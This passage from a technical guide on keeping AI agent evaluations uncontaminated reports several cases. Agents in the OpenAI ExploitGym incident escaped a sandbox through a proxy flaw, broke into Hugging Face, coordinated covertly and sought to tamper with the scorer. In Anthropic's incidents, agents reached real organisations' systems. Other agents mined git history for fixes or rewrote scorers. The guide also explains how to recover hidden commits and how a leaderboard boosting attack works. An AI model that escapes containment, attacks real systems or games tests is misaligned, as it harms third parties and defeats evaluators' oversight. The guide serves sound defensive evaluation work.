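A blocklist can contain only addresses that someone has already connected with the benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA required an access request on Hugging Face, but anyone with access could download the data and upload an open copy. Such copies caused the contamination that Han and colleagues measured. They asked for several copies to be removed or restricted, but new ones can soon appear under different names.

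Some developers put a canary string in their benchmarks, a unique marker that helps companies keep the benchmark out of their training data. An evaluator could also search retrieved pages for this string. Han and colleagues found that many copies lacked it, and that some uploaders had removed it from copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

Answers can also appear on pages that are not copies of the dataset. Research papers print sample questions, and benchmark writers often base questions on material already online. Publishing an agent's logs can spread the questions further. Han and colleagues released their complete logs on Hugging Face so that others could audit the results, but they acknowledge that the material could help someone game an evaluation.

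The evaluator can filter pages by their text instead of their address, comparing every retrieved page with the benchmark's questions and withholding any page that contains one. This catches exact copies on sites the evaluator doesn't know about, but misses translations, paraphrases and pictures of the questions. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with an audit of the logs, and reporting the filters alongside the score.

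An evaluator can broaden the blocklist by excluding whole hosts, but this also blocks the legitimate material on them. Han and colleagues suggest testing search agents on benchmarks designed for web research, such as BrowseComp, which measure how well an agent finds information. Copies of those benchmarks can leak too, so the evaluator still needs filters.

### The sandbox that allowed only package installation

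In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from sandboxes that were supposed to let them use the network only to install packages. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which they must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Package requests went to a caching proxy inside OpenAI's network. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in the proxy's software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, expecting it to hold ExploitGym solutions, and took solutions from its production database.

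The proxy was a weak point because the sandboxes could reach it and it had internet access. A mirror that the evaluator fills in advance and then disconnects from the internet would have closed that route. But the agents, which were supposed to work separately, also used the proxy to leave messages for one another, and a shared service can carry answers between runs even when it is offline. Giving each run its own read-only copy of the packages would prevent this.

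OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. An internal team had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day OpenAI says it rebuilt the service.

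OpenAI and outside investigators emphasise different motives. In July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and in August it still named looking up solutions as a primary driver. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

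The two accounts are compatible. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct secret string by cheating. Some had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the intended vulnerability, and they told the others. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the string alone would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the extra effort did not raise their scores. Evaluators should therefore expect that agents may try to get out of a sandbox even when they already have the answer.

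Some agents pose more risk than others. These agents were running with reduced safeguards, had very large reasoning budgets and faced extremely hard tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

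The behaviour also occurred outside security tests. OpenAI describes an agent in training that was asked to recreate a software package. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, obtained the original code and copied it into its submission. Isolation can therefore fail in coding tasks too, if the agent is capable enough and the test machinery can reach the original code.

OpenAI is now building its networks so that compromising one sandbox or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. It says the wider security and alignment work after the incident took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. A university group with one server could not easily copy such a system, but it can reduce the number of services the agent can reach.

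### Evaluations that were online by mistake

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had been connected to the internet while everyone involved believed they were offline. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations.

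The prompt told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out. Neither company knew this until the review. The open connection could also have undermined the scores, because an agent that can reach a real company's website can look up a solution.

The false statement in the prompt made matters worse, because the agents mostly took the real systems they came across for part of the simulation. Anthropic now recommends telling the agent that it should not access the internet, instead of saying that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the evaluator has misconfigured the network, when a claim of no access would be false and could lead the agent to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

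The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which went unnoticed for more than six months until Anthropic found it in another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again. It took a very large search to establish which runs had been online.

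According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had also reached the public internet after being told they had no access. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a breach by one of its models, and that Google traced an incident to a test environment left online. When several developers share a supplier, one mistake by that supplier can leave all their evaluations connected to the internet.

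### Testing the isolation before the run

Anthropic believes checking every internet route before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. It now asks its testing partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation.

The simplest way to test the restrictions is to try connections from inside the sandbox with the agent's permissions. In an offline sandbox, requests to public websites should fail. With an allowlist, the approved packages should install, but a later release containing the fix should be unavailable. With a blocklist, the evaluator should try to reach a forbidden site through the search tool and the command line, and also through an alias. Reading the configuration file is not enough, because it shows only the intended restrictions. The evaluator should repeat the test after any change to the software, the supplier or the machines.

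Anthropic also recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise this test, which should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.

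These tests are better at finding mistakes than at finding unknown vulnerabilities. A single web request could have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environments, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still found a way out. Anthropic says it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It has since added software that blocks an agent's action and ends the run if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

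In October 2026, Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune reports that the company had found more cases, outside its cybersecurity tests, of Claude models misusing real websites, including some run by government agencies. The restrictions will stay until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in testing, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, so scores from the offline versions may not be comparable with earlier results.

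## Removing answers from the repository and the task files

Evaluators often leave the fix inside an offline sandbox without noticing. To turn a real bug into a task, the evaluator usually downloads the whole project long after its maintainers fixed the bug, then restores the files to their state before the fix. But the download also contains the project's history up to that day, including the fix. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that the main branch in its container images was typically thousands of commits ahead of the version the agent had to fix.

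### What git keeps after a checkout

A commit is a saved snapshot of a project's files, with a message and a link to the commit or commits before it. Git stores commits in a hidden folder called `.git`, along with several kinds of record that lead to them:

| Record | What it is | How it can lead to the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | A name for the newest commit in a line of work | The main branch still points to the newest commit in the download |
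| Tag | A fixed name for one commit, usually a release | Releases made after the fix usually contain it |
| Remote reference | A note of where a branch stood on the server at last contact | It points to later commits even when the agent is offline |
| Reflog | A local log of where branches and the working copy have pointed | It may list the newest commit, from before the evaluator went back |
| Unreachable object | Stored data that no name leads to any more | It stays readable until git cleans up |

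Checking out an old commit replaces the files in the working folder and moves HEAD, git's marker for the current commit, but it doesn't delete later commits. `git log` then shows only the current commit and its ancestors, so the history appears to end before the fix. `git log --all` starts from every branch, tag and remote reference, so it also shows the later commits. The agent can then print the fix with `git show`.

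An agent can also search the history for a particular line of code, look up tags, inspect the reflog or query the stored objects directly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists these as signs of "repository-history mining". Most of them are also ordinary developer commands, so a monitor has to check what the agent found as well as the commands it ran.

### The loophole in SWE-bench Verified

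In 2025, Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues at Meta reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents were reading later commits. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was working on version 5.2.4 of pytest, a Python testing tool, when it found that a later version had fixed the bug. It concluded that it should apply the same fix.

The maintainers had believed their existing code was enough to hide the later history. An obvious precaution is to remove the remote, the stored address of the server the project came from. This stops git from fetching more from that address and deletes the remote references, but the later commits stay on the disk, and any local branches and tags still lead to them.

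One maintainer said that the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but that estimate was uncertain because it was based on a quick preliminary search of published trajectories, with no automatic way to check them all. CAISI later searched its own logs, which covered 498 of the 500 tasks with one attempt per model. It found a few cases in which Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits, but none in which a model had read the official fix for its task. In one case, Opus 4 searched the commit log for a string of numbers from the tests and found a later commit that changed related tests, which could have helped it even without the fix.

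Training can also sharply increase how often a model looks past the current commit, even if finished models rarely do so. Liu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and left the commit history in place. The share of attempts in which the model looked ahead rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking ahead added 0.30 to the average reward, where a solved task normally earns 1. A model trained this way may also look ahead during evaluations.

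The maintainers then released new images without the later commits, and Liu and colleagues describe the current SWE-bench Verified images as clean. Evaluators who had stored older images still had to replace them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from Xiaomi, says its developers found the tasks' fixes in the official images and switched to the newest ones. They had also seen another model, Qwen3-32B, looking at later commits during training on the unprocessed images.

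### The same fault in other benchmarks

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues reported that a training run for Poolside's Laguna M.1 model had improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. On one task, they found that the agent had searched all commit messages for a function name, picked the most relevant commit and printed its full changes.

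They then found the same fault in three other benchmarks. Multi-SWE-bench also left the later history in place. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not have the fault, but an evaluator who built new images with its code would reintroduce it. SWE-bench Multilingual removed the other branches but kept tags that might lead to the fix.

A user reported the problem in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, but Liu and colleagues still found fixes in its original images in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) removed the later history from the images in their revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released the same month.

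The loophole had also inflated a published result. IQuest-Coder-V1 is an open-source coding model from the research division of Ubiquant, a Beijing hedge fund. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fixes.

Counting those answers as failures would reduce the score to about 61%, which could be too harsh because the model might have solved some of those tasks without help. Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a secondary summary of the release, gives a score of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified but doesn't explain how it relates to the earlier claim. If it came from a rerun on clean images, the model lost only about five points and could solve most of the tasks where it had copied answers.

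### Cleaning the repository

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a simple repair in June 2026: delete the history before the agent starts and restore it only for scoring. With a search for leftovers added, the full procedure is:

1. Save the original `.git` folder somewhere the agent cannot reach.
2. Delete `.git` from the project, then create a new repository with a single commit that contains the files from before the fix.
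3. Search the rest of the sandbox for surviving tags in other copies of the repository, package caches, installed versions of the project, build folders and configuration files.
4. Run the agent and save its changes.
5. Restore the original history for scoring, after the agent has stopped.

Restoring the git history matters because some projects get their version number from git tags, and their tests may fail without the tags. Doing this in a fresh container also keeps the history away from any program the agent left running.

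The evaluator should then test the result by searching for the answer with the same permissions as the agent. A text search for a distinctive line of the fix will find plain copies, but not copies inside git's stored objects, which are compressed. To check for those, the evaluator can try to open the fixing commit in git by its identifier. If it opens, the agent can still read the fix. Package archives are usually compressed too, so the evaluator has to unpack them before searching.

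### Leftover copies, configuration files and instructions

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with reinforcement learning, describes leaks that remain after an evaluator removes the git history. In CodeWorld, one of its training environments, a model copied the required code from `build/lib`, a folder where Python's build tools put copies of a project's source files. In FeatureBench, a coding benchmark, the model found the required code in a parallel source folder, copied it and fixed the resulting import errors. In response, the developers deleted build products, parallel source folders and installed copies of the target projects, as well as the git history that exposed fixes.

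Whether an installed copy of the project is a risk depends on the task. In a bug-fixing task, only a newer copy is a risk, because the old version contains the same bug. If the evaluator has deleted a function and asked the agent to rewrite it, even a copy of the old version contains the answer. If the tests need the project to be installed, the evaluator can link the installation to the folder that the agent edits.

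A leak like the Cybench solution string in CAISI's configuration file is easier to find before a run, because the answer is a fixed string and the evaluator can search every readable file for it.

Task instructions can also reveal the answer. Dan and colleagues classed the instructions of 22 of the 731 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks as leaking test or solution details. One instruction, for the email program Tutanota, specified which error-handling block to change and in which function. The rewritten version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. But reviewers do not always agree on what counts as a leak. Engineers checked every problem flagged by the automated audits and rejected flags for leaked solutions more often than any other type.

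### Arctic-SWE: pruned history and a closed network

Liu and colleagues remove later commits from the existing repository instead of creating a new one. When they prepare each container, they:

1. detach HEAD from its branch, so that deleting the branch doesn't lose the agent's starting point;
2. delete every branch, tag and other reference;
3. remove every remote;
4. clear the reflog;
5. run git's clean-up command to delete objects that nothing leads to any more.

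A failure in any of these steps does not stop the run, because the researchers did not want a slow clean-up to ruin a training attempt. They check afterwards that no references or remotes remain, which is how they found that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without any pruning.

However, the check can miss a failed clean-up. If the first four steps succeed and the clean-up fails, no references remain, but the fixing commit is still on the disk, where an agent can find it by listing git's stored objects. Trying to open that commit by its identifier would detect the failure.

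The sandboxes also block direct outgoing traffic, so agents can reach only a package proxy and the training system. The official tests for nine SWE-bench Verified tasks need the internet, so even a correct fix fails offline. Liu and colleagues excluded these nine tasks and eight others with unrelated defects, leaving 483.

To find out what these measures prevent, they ran an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-Bench Pro trials with the history intact and the network open, and compared the results with those from the sealed setting:

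| Outcome | Open setting | Sealed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Runs with improper access | 19 | 0 |
| Found the fixing commit in git | 17 | 0 |

In the open setting, seven runs also fetched source code over the network and 13 read the official tests. A run could use more than one of these routes. All 19 runs with improper access counted as solved, so only 20 solutions involved no improper access. In the sealed setting, the agent solved 30 tasks. If the two settings used the same tasks, this suggests that the agent could have solved about half of the 19 without cheating.

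Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with copying from GitHub. A frontier model had copied official solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those after the researchers blocked GitHub. An agent that copies an answer may therefore be able to solve the task without copying, so scoring every copied answer as a failure can make the agent look weaker than it is.

The 15-point gap in Liu and colleagues' results is a rough estimate, because it comes from one model and a difference of nine trials out of 60. It also combines the effects of git history and network access. History was clearly the main route for this agent, but its share varies. Liu and colleagues report that Cursor traced only 9% of the reward hacks it found to git history. Smaller models were also much less likely to exploit the open setting, so an evaluator who tests that setting only with a weak model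 may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

### Keeping past commits while removing later ones

Deleting the whole history also removes information that developers legitimately use. They may need to read a commit message to understand an odd line of code. They can also use `git blame` to see which commit last changed each line, and `git bisect` to help find the commit that introduced a bug. An agent with a single-commit repository can do none of this, unlike a programmer fixing the same bug at work.

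Keeping past commits while removing later ones preserves these uses. In its benchmark of coding agents, Superconductor keeps the starting commit and its ancestors, removes all remotes and other references, clears the reflog and deletes unreachable objects. The agent can still make commits, compare versions and read earlier history. Poolside prunes only what is outside the current branch, and the Arctic-SWE procedure also keeps the ancestors.

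The evaluator should keep only the agent's starting commit and its ancestors, rather than every commit made before a cutoff date. A developer may have written the fix on a separate branch before the date of the starting commit, and the maintainers may have merged it later. A date cutoff would keep that fix, but selecting by ancestry removes it. An ancestor may still contain a failed attempt at the same repair, which could give the agent a useful hint. Under CAISI's test this isn't contamination, because a programmer working on the bug at the time could have read it too.

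The drawback is that the evaluator has to remove every route to the later commits, and tags can easily survive, as SWE-bench Multilingual shows. Creating a new repository removes the old references in one step.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured the effect of removing only the later commits. They compared scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro containers with scores on cleaned ones that kept the commits up to the starting point. The leaked commits had raised the share of tasks that affected models solved on a single attempt by up to 6.9%. This comparison isolates the effect of later commits better than Liu and colleagues' comparison, which also changed network access.

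Neither comparison measures how much an agent loses when past history is also removed. An evaluator could measure this by running the same agent on three versions of each task: the original repository, one with past commits only, and one with a single commit. The difference between the first two would show the effect of the leak, and the difference between the last two would show how much the agent gains from legitimate history. The gain is probably largest for bugs that a recent commit introduced, because that commit is a direct clue to the repair.

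## Keeping the test set hidden

An evaluator can delete a published fix from the agent's folder, but must keep the test labels to score the result. Evaluators usually give the agent training data, and perhaps a public test split, and keep a hidden test set on another machine. A separate process then scores the agent's output on the hidden set.

### What the evaluator can hide

Depending on the task, the evaluator can hide the labels, the questions, the unit tests or the whole task:

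| Hidden from the agent | What the agent submits | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A prediction for each test item | Look up the items, or label them itself |
| Questions and labels | A trained model or a program | Train on a public copy of the questions |
| Unit tests | A changed codebase | Copy a published fix |
| The whole task, until the run starts | Whatever the task asks for | Look up the public material behind the task |

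Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, typically publishes the test items and hides only the labels. This is riskier when the competitor is a language model. If the task is to train a classifier for film reviews, the agent can read the unlabelled reviews and write the labels itself. Its predictions may be good, but they do not show that it can train a classifier. Hiding the reviews as well prevents this, because the agent has to submit a working model, which someone else then runs on the hidden reviews.

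The evaluator then has to run code that the agent wrote, and this code could read any labels it can access. It is safer to run the submission in an offline sandbox that contains only the test inputs, collect its predictions, and compare them with the labels in a separate process.

Hidden unit tests stop an agent from writing code that handles only the tested cases, but not from copying the maintainers' fix.

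### Why a downloadable test set is not hidden

A test set is not hidden if the agent can download it elsewhere. PostTrainBench's agents could get test questions from Hugging Face, so moving the evaluation script out of their sandbox would not have been enough. Shuffling the items or removing the benchmark's name does not help much either, because an agent can match a question's text to a public copy. The evaluator has to block access to the copies or write new questions.

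Newly written questions can still have answers that are already public. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by the remedy that fails to stop it, and argue that a private test set prevents only direct contamination, in which the test items themselves enter a model's training data. Their example is a private clinical genomics benchmark whose questions come from published case reports. A model may have learned the answers from those reports, and an agent with web access could find them during the run.

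Private source material avoids this problem. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from what Scale Labs describes as 18 proprietary startup codebases, so the fixes were never on a public site. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses original tasks written by experts, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and checks the tasks for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets.

### RewardHackingAgents: locking the labels and the scorer

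An agent that cannot read the labels may still be able to change the program that computes its score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested defences against both attacks using three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying photographs from CIFAR-10, and judging the sentiment of sentences from SST-2.

They wrote a scripted attacker that edited the evaluation script and read test data during training. They ran it under four regimes, with 120 episodes for each regime and language model, or 40 per task. The two models gave identical results:

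| Regime | Tampering succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Atinafu and Cohen locked the scorer by computing the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the agent's folder. They also made any attempt to open the test data files during training fail with an error. Each protection stopped one attack but not the other, so an evaluator needs both.

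The 120 episodes repeat the same scripted attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well the protections would work against others. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their file logging can miss reads made by a subprocess, a second program that the first one starts. An agent with a command line can easily start one. Keeping the labels on another machine would close this gap.

They also ran agents without a script, asking them only to improve the metric. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the episodes and never opened the test data during training. The tampering rate is hard to interpret because two agent designs contributed equal numbers of episodes, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never. The absence of data leakage isn't very reassuring because the models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), are much weaker than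 the agents that trained on test data in PostTrainBench.

Using both protections increased the median runtime by about 2% when the agent made no changes to the code. With the unscripted agents, locking the scorer increased it by roughly 25–31%, because they triggered more evaluations and each one needed extra checks. Blocking the test data alone added only a few per cent. The overhead would probably be a smaller share of the runtime in a task with hours of model training.

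### BAITBENCH: shortcuts that fail on hidden data

A shortcut in the public data can inflate an agent's score even when the agent leaves the labels and the scorer alone. *BAITBENCH* plants a shortcut in each of three tasks on synthetic tables of numbers, then measures how the agent's solution performs on hidden data without the shortcut.

In the first task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict a number *y*:

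*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

Here *x* is a list of 50 features, *β* holds their weights, and *b*ₑ is an offset specific to entity *e*. The features cannot predict the offset, but each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set, so the agent can estimate the offset from the training rows. The features account for about 40% of the variation in *y*, the offset for another 40%, and noise for the rest. An agent that uses the offset can therefore predict the public test set far better, but the advantage disappears on the hidden set, where all the entities are new.

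The second task puts four near-copies of every public test row in the training data, each with that row's exact target value. The hidden test rows have no such copies. In the third task, the labels are assigned by coin flip, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

The researchers tested seven agents and gave two language-model judges the evidence from each run. The judges found reward hacking, where the agent raised its score without achieving the task's purpose, in 57.1% of their judgements. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

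The public and hidden scores differed much more in the runs that the judges flagged:

| Measure | Median gap, judged as reward hacking | Median gap, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, first two tasks | 1.005 | 0.012 |
| Accuracy, coin-flip task | 25 points | 0.5 points |

The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so these gaps do not independently confirm their judgements. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but seeing the same scores may have helped them agree. They agreed least on the coin-flip task, where chance can produce a large gap. The smallest public test set had 20 rows, so a random guesser's accuracy on it has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

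The 57.1% figure also doesn't measure deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to count a run as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent to rely on the shortcut. Half of the runs had no rule against such shortcuts, although their instructions did forbid using the public test labels directly. Predicting a returning customer's spending from past purchases is sensible if the model will serve the same customers, and fails only if it has to work for new ones. An agent may not know which case the evaluator has in mind.

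In the other half of the runs, the researchers told agents not to rely on contamination, benchmark artefacts or anything else that would make the public score misleading. The instruction reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, though this could be due to chance.

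BAITBENCH's hidden set exposed the shortcuts because the researchers built it from new entities and fresh rows. If they had set aside random rows from the original data, the same entities would have appeared in both sets and the scores would have stayed inflated. An evaluator with medical data should therefore hide all the records from some patients, or from some hospitals if the model has to work in new ones.

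### How repeated scoring leaks information

An agent can also overfit to a hidden set without seeing any of it, if it can ask for its score many times. Suppose a test has *n* = 1,000 yes-or-no items and the agent guesses at random, so its true accuracy is 50%. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

If the agent submits *k* independent sets of guesses and keeps the best, the expected gain from luck is at most about 1.6 × √(2 ln *k*) points, or 5.9 points for *k* = 1,000. The actual average gain is nearer 5 points, but the best submission can easily look almost 6 points better than it is. On a new test, its expected score would be 50%.

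The agent can do much better by combining its guesses. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a "boosting attack" that works as follows:

1. Submit many random sets of labels.
2. Keep those that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the remaining sets chose.

Each set of guesses that scores above 50% agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages. With *k* sets of guesses on *n* items, the vote's gain over 50% grows with √(*k*/*n*), whereas picking the single best set gains only about √(log *k*/*n*). With 1,000 sets on 1,000 items, the vote scores about 71%, by a normal approximation. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that computed scores from 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The score on those 4,000 became badly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

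Ordinary research practice can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and random labels. The analyst measured how each of 10,000 attributes correlated with the label, kept those that showed the same pattern in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The held-out set was no longer a fair test because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

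Agents in research tasks do much the same when they change the code, check the score and keep whatever improves it. This does not always cause serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little sign of it in a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, which had 200 teams and 1,785 scored submissions. They suggest that people learn little about the hidden labels if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best. But the teams averaged about nine submissions each, and an agent could make that many in minutes.

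### Limiting the feedback

The safest approach is to score the agent on the hidden set once, after it has finished. The agent can set aside part of its training data to check its progress. If it needs feedback on unseen data, the evaluator can use two hidden sets, one for scores during the run and one for the final result. Kaggle does this with its public and private leaderboards, and also limits how often teams can submit.

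Coarser feedback also slows the leak, but rounding the score helps only if the steps are large. Blum and Hardt show that their attack still works with rounding steps of up to 1/√*n* for a test set of *n* items, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which offered almost no protection.

An alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants can't build on small gains that come from luck. With a suitable margin, its worst-case error after *k* submissions on *n* test items grows with (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), so even a very large number of submissions has a limited effect. The error of Kaggle's method can grow with √*k*.

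Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the hidden result with random noise added. The system stops responding after a fixed number of these noisy answers. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in their simulation, although they used looser settings than their mathematical guarantee requires.

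These methods work less well when several participants pool their results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs a test set that grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Parallel runs of the same agent can act like extra accounts if they share information, so an evaluator should count their submissions together. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on the hidden set and reports only the best score can also overstate the agent's performance, because the best score is partly due to luck.

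### What private sets cost

Outsiders can't check the questions in a private test set the way OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI audited the benchmark after frontier models' pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, using model attempts and records of failures to flag likely flaws. An organisation with a private set could allow some outside checking by hiring independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

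Private sets are also often small, because original questions take expert time to write. With ExpertCrowd-SWE's 76 private tasks, a pass rate of 50% has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, so two agents' pass rates would have to differ widely to be reliably distinguished.

Testing a model through its developer's servers exposes the questions to that developer. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, calls the set it uses for this purpose "semi-private". The organisation requires developers to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that limited leakage is possible over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

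According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks and another 120 fully private ones, which determine the final competition scores. A fully private set works only if the system runs on machines the organiser controls. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* bans internet access during evaluation, which combines a hidden set with network isolation. The ban also rules out models available only through a developer's servers, including many of the strongest.

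Another exception can arise when an AI company funds the test. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems, and has access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI holds some back. A test set described as private may therefore be hidden from the public but not from the company whose model is being tested.

### Reading a gap between public and private scores

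If a model has seen the public questions or their answers, it should do better on the public set than on a private one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines this gap for a model *m* as

gap(*m*) = score(*m*, public) − score(*m*, matched control)

where the matched control is a set of unreleased tasks of similar difficulty. The comparison is only as good as the match, and many private sets are not designed to match the public ones.

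Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the benchmark's public tasks and 17.8% of its private commercial ones. In October 2026, Morph, a software vendor, listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. The second gap is about twice as large in points (10 versus 5) but smaller as a share of the public score (16% versus 22%). Neither gap proves leakage, because the commercial tasks come from different codebases and Scale AI describes them as harder.

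A fairer comparison would use the benchmark's third set. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes it as 858 held-out tasks that mirror the public set but come from other repositories. Scale AI is keeping these tasks private to test for overfitting later.

Even when tasks are split at random, a model's scores on the public and hidden sets can differ by chance. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. The gap between a model's public and private scores ranges from −0.8 to +9.6 points, and most models do better on the public half. With sets of this size, the standard error of the gap can be about 3 points for one model. All the models also face the same two halves, so a slightly easier public half would raise all their gaps. OpenAI's models had an average gap of 8.4 points, compared with 3.8 for open-source models, which is harder to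 explain by task difficulty alone. But the comparison covers few models, and *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate further.

Human tuning can also produce a gap. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-built harness, while every frontier model scored below 1% on the whole benchmark. People had designed the harness for a task they could see, so the model could score well on that task without having the answers.

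Careful matching reduces these problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a question-answering benchmark whose private versions had to pass four statistical checks for similarity. Public scores were still up to 16 points higher than private ones. That is better evidence that exposure raised the public scores, but it does not show how. The models may have memorised the questions, or developers may have tuned them on the public set. An agent with web access could also look up answers during the run.

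The absence of a gap between public and private scores does not rule out leakage either, because both sets may have leaked or the private tasks may be easier. An evaluator can learn more by taking a model whose training ended before the public set appeared and testing it without network access. If that model shows the same gap, the public tasks are probably easier. If the gap appears only in newer models, or only when the agent can go online, leakage becomes more likely.

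## Monitoring what the agent did

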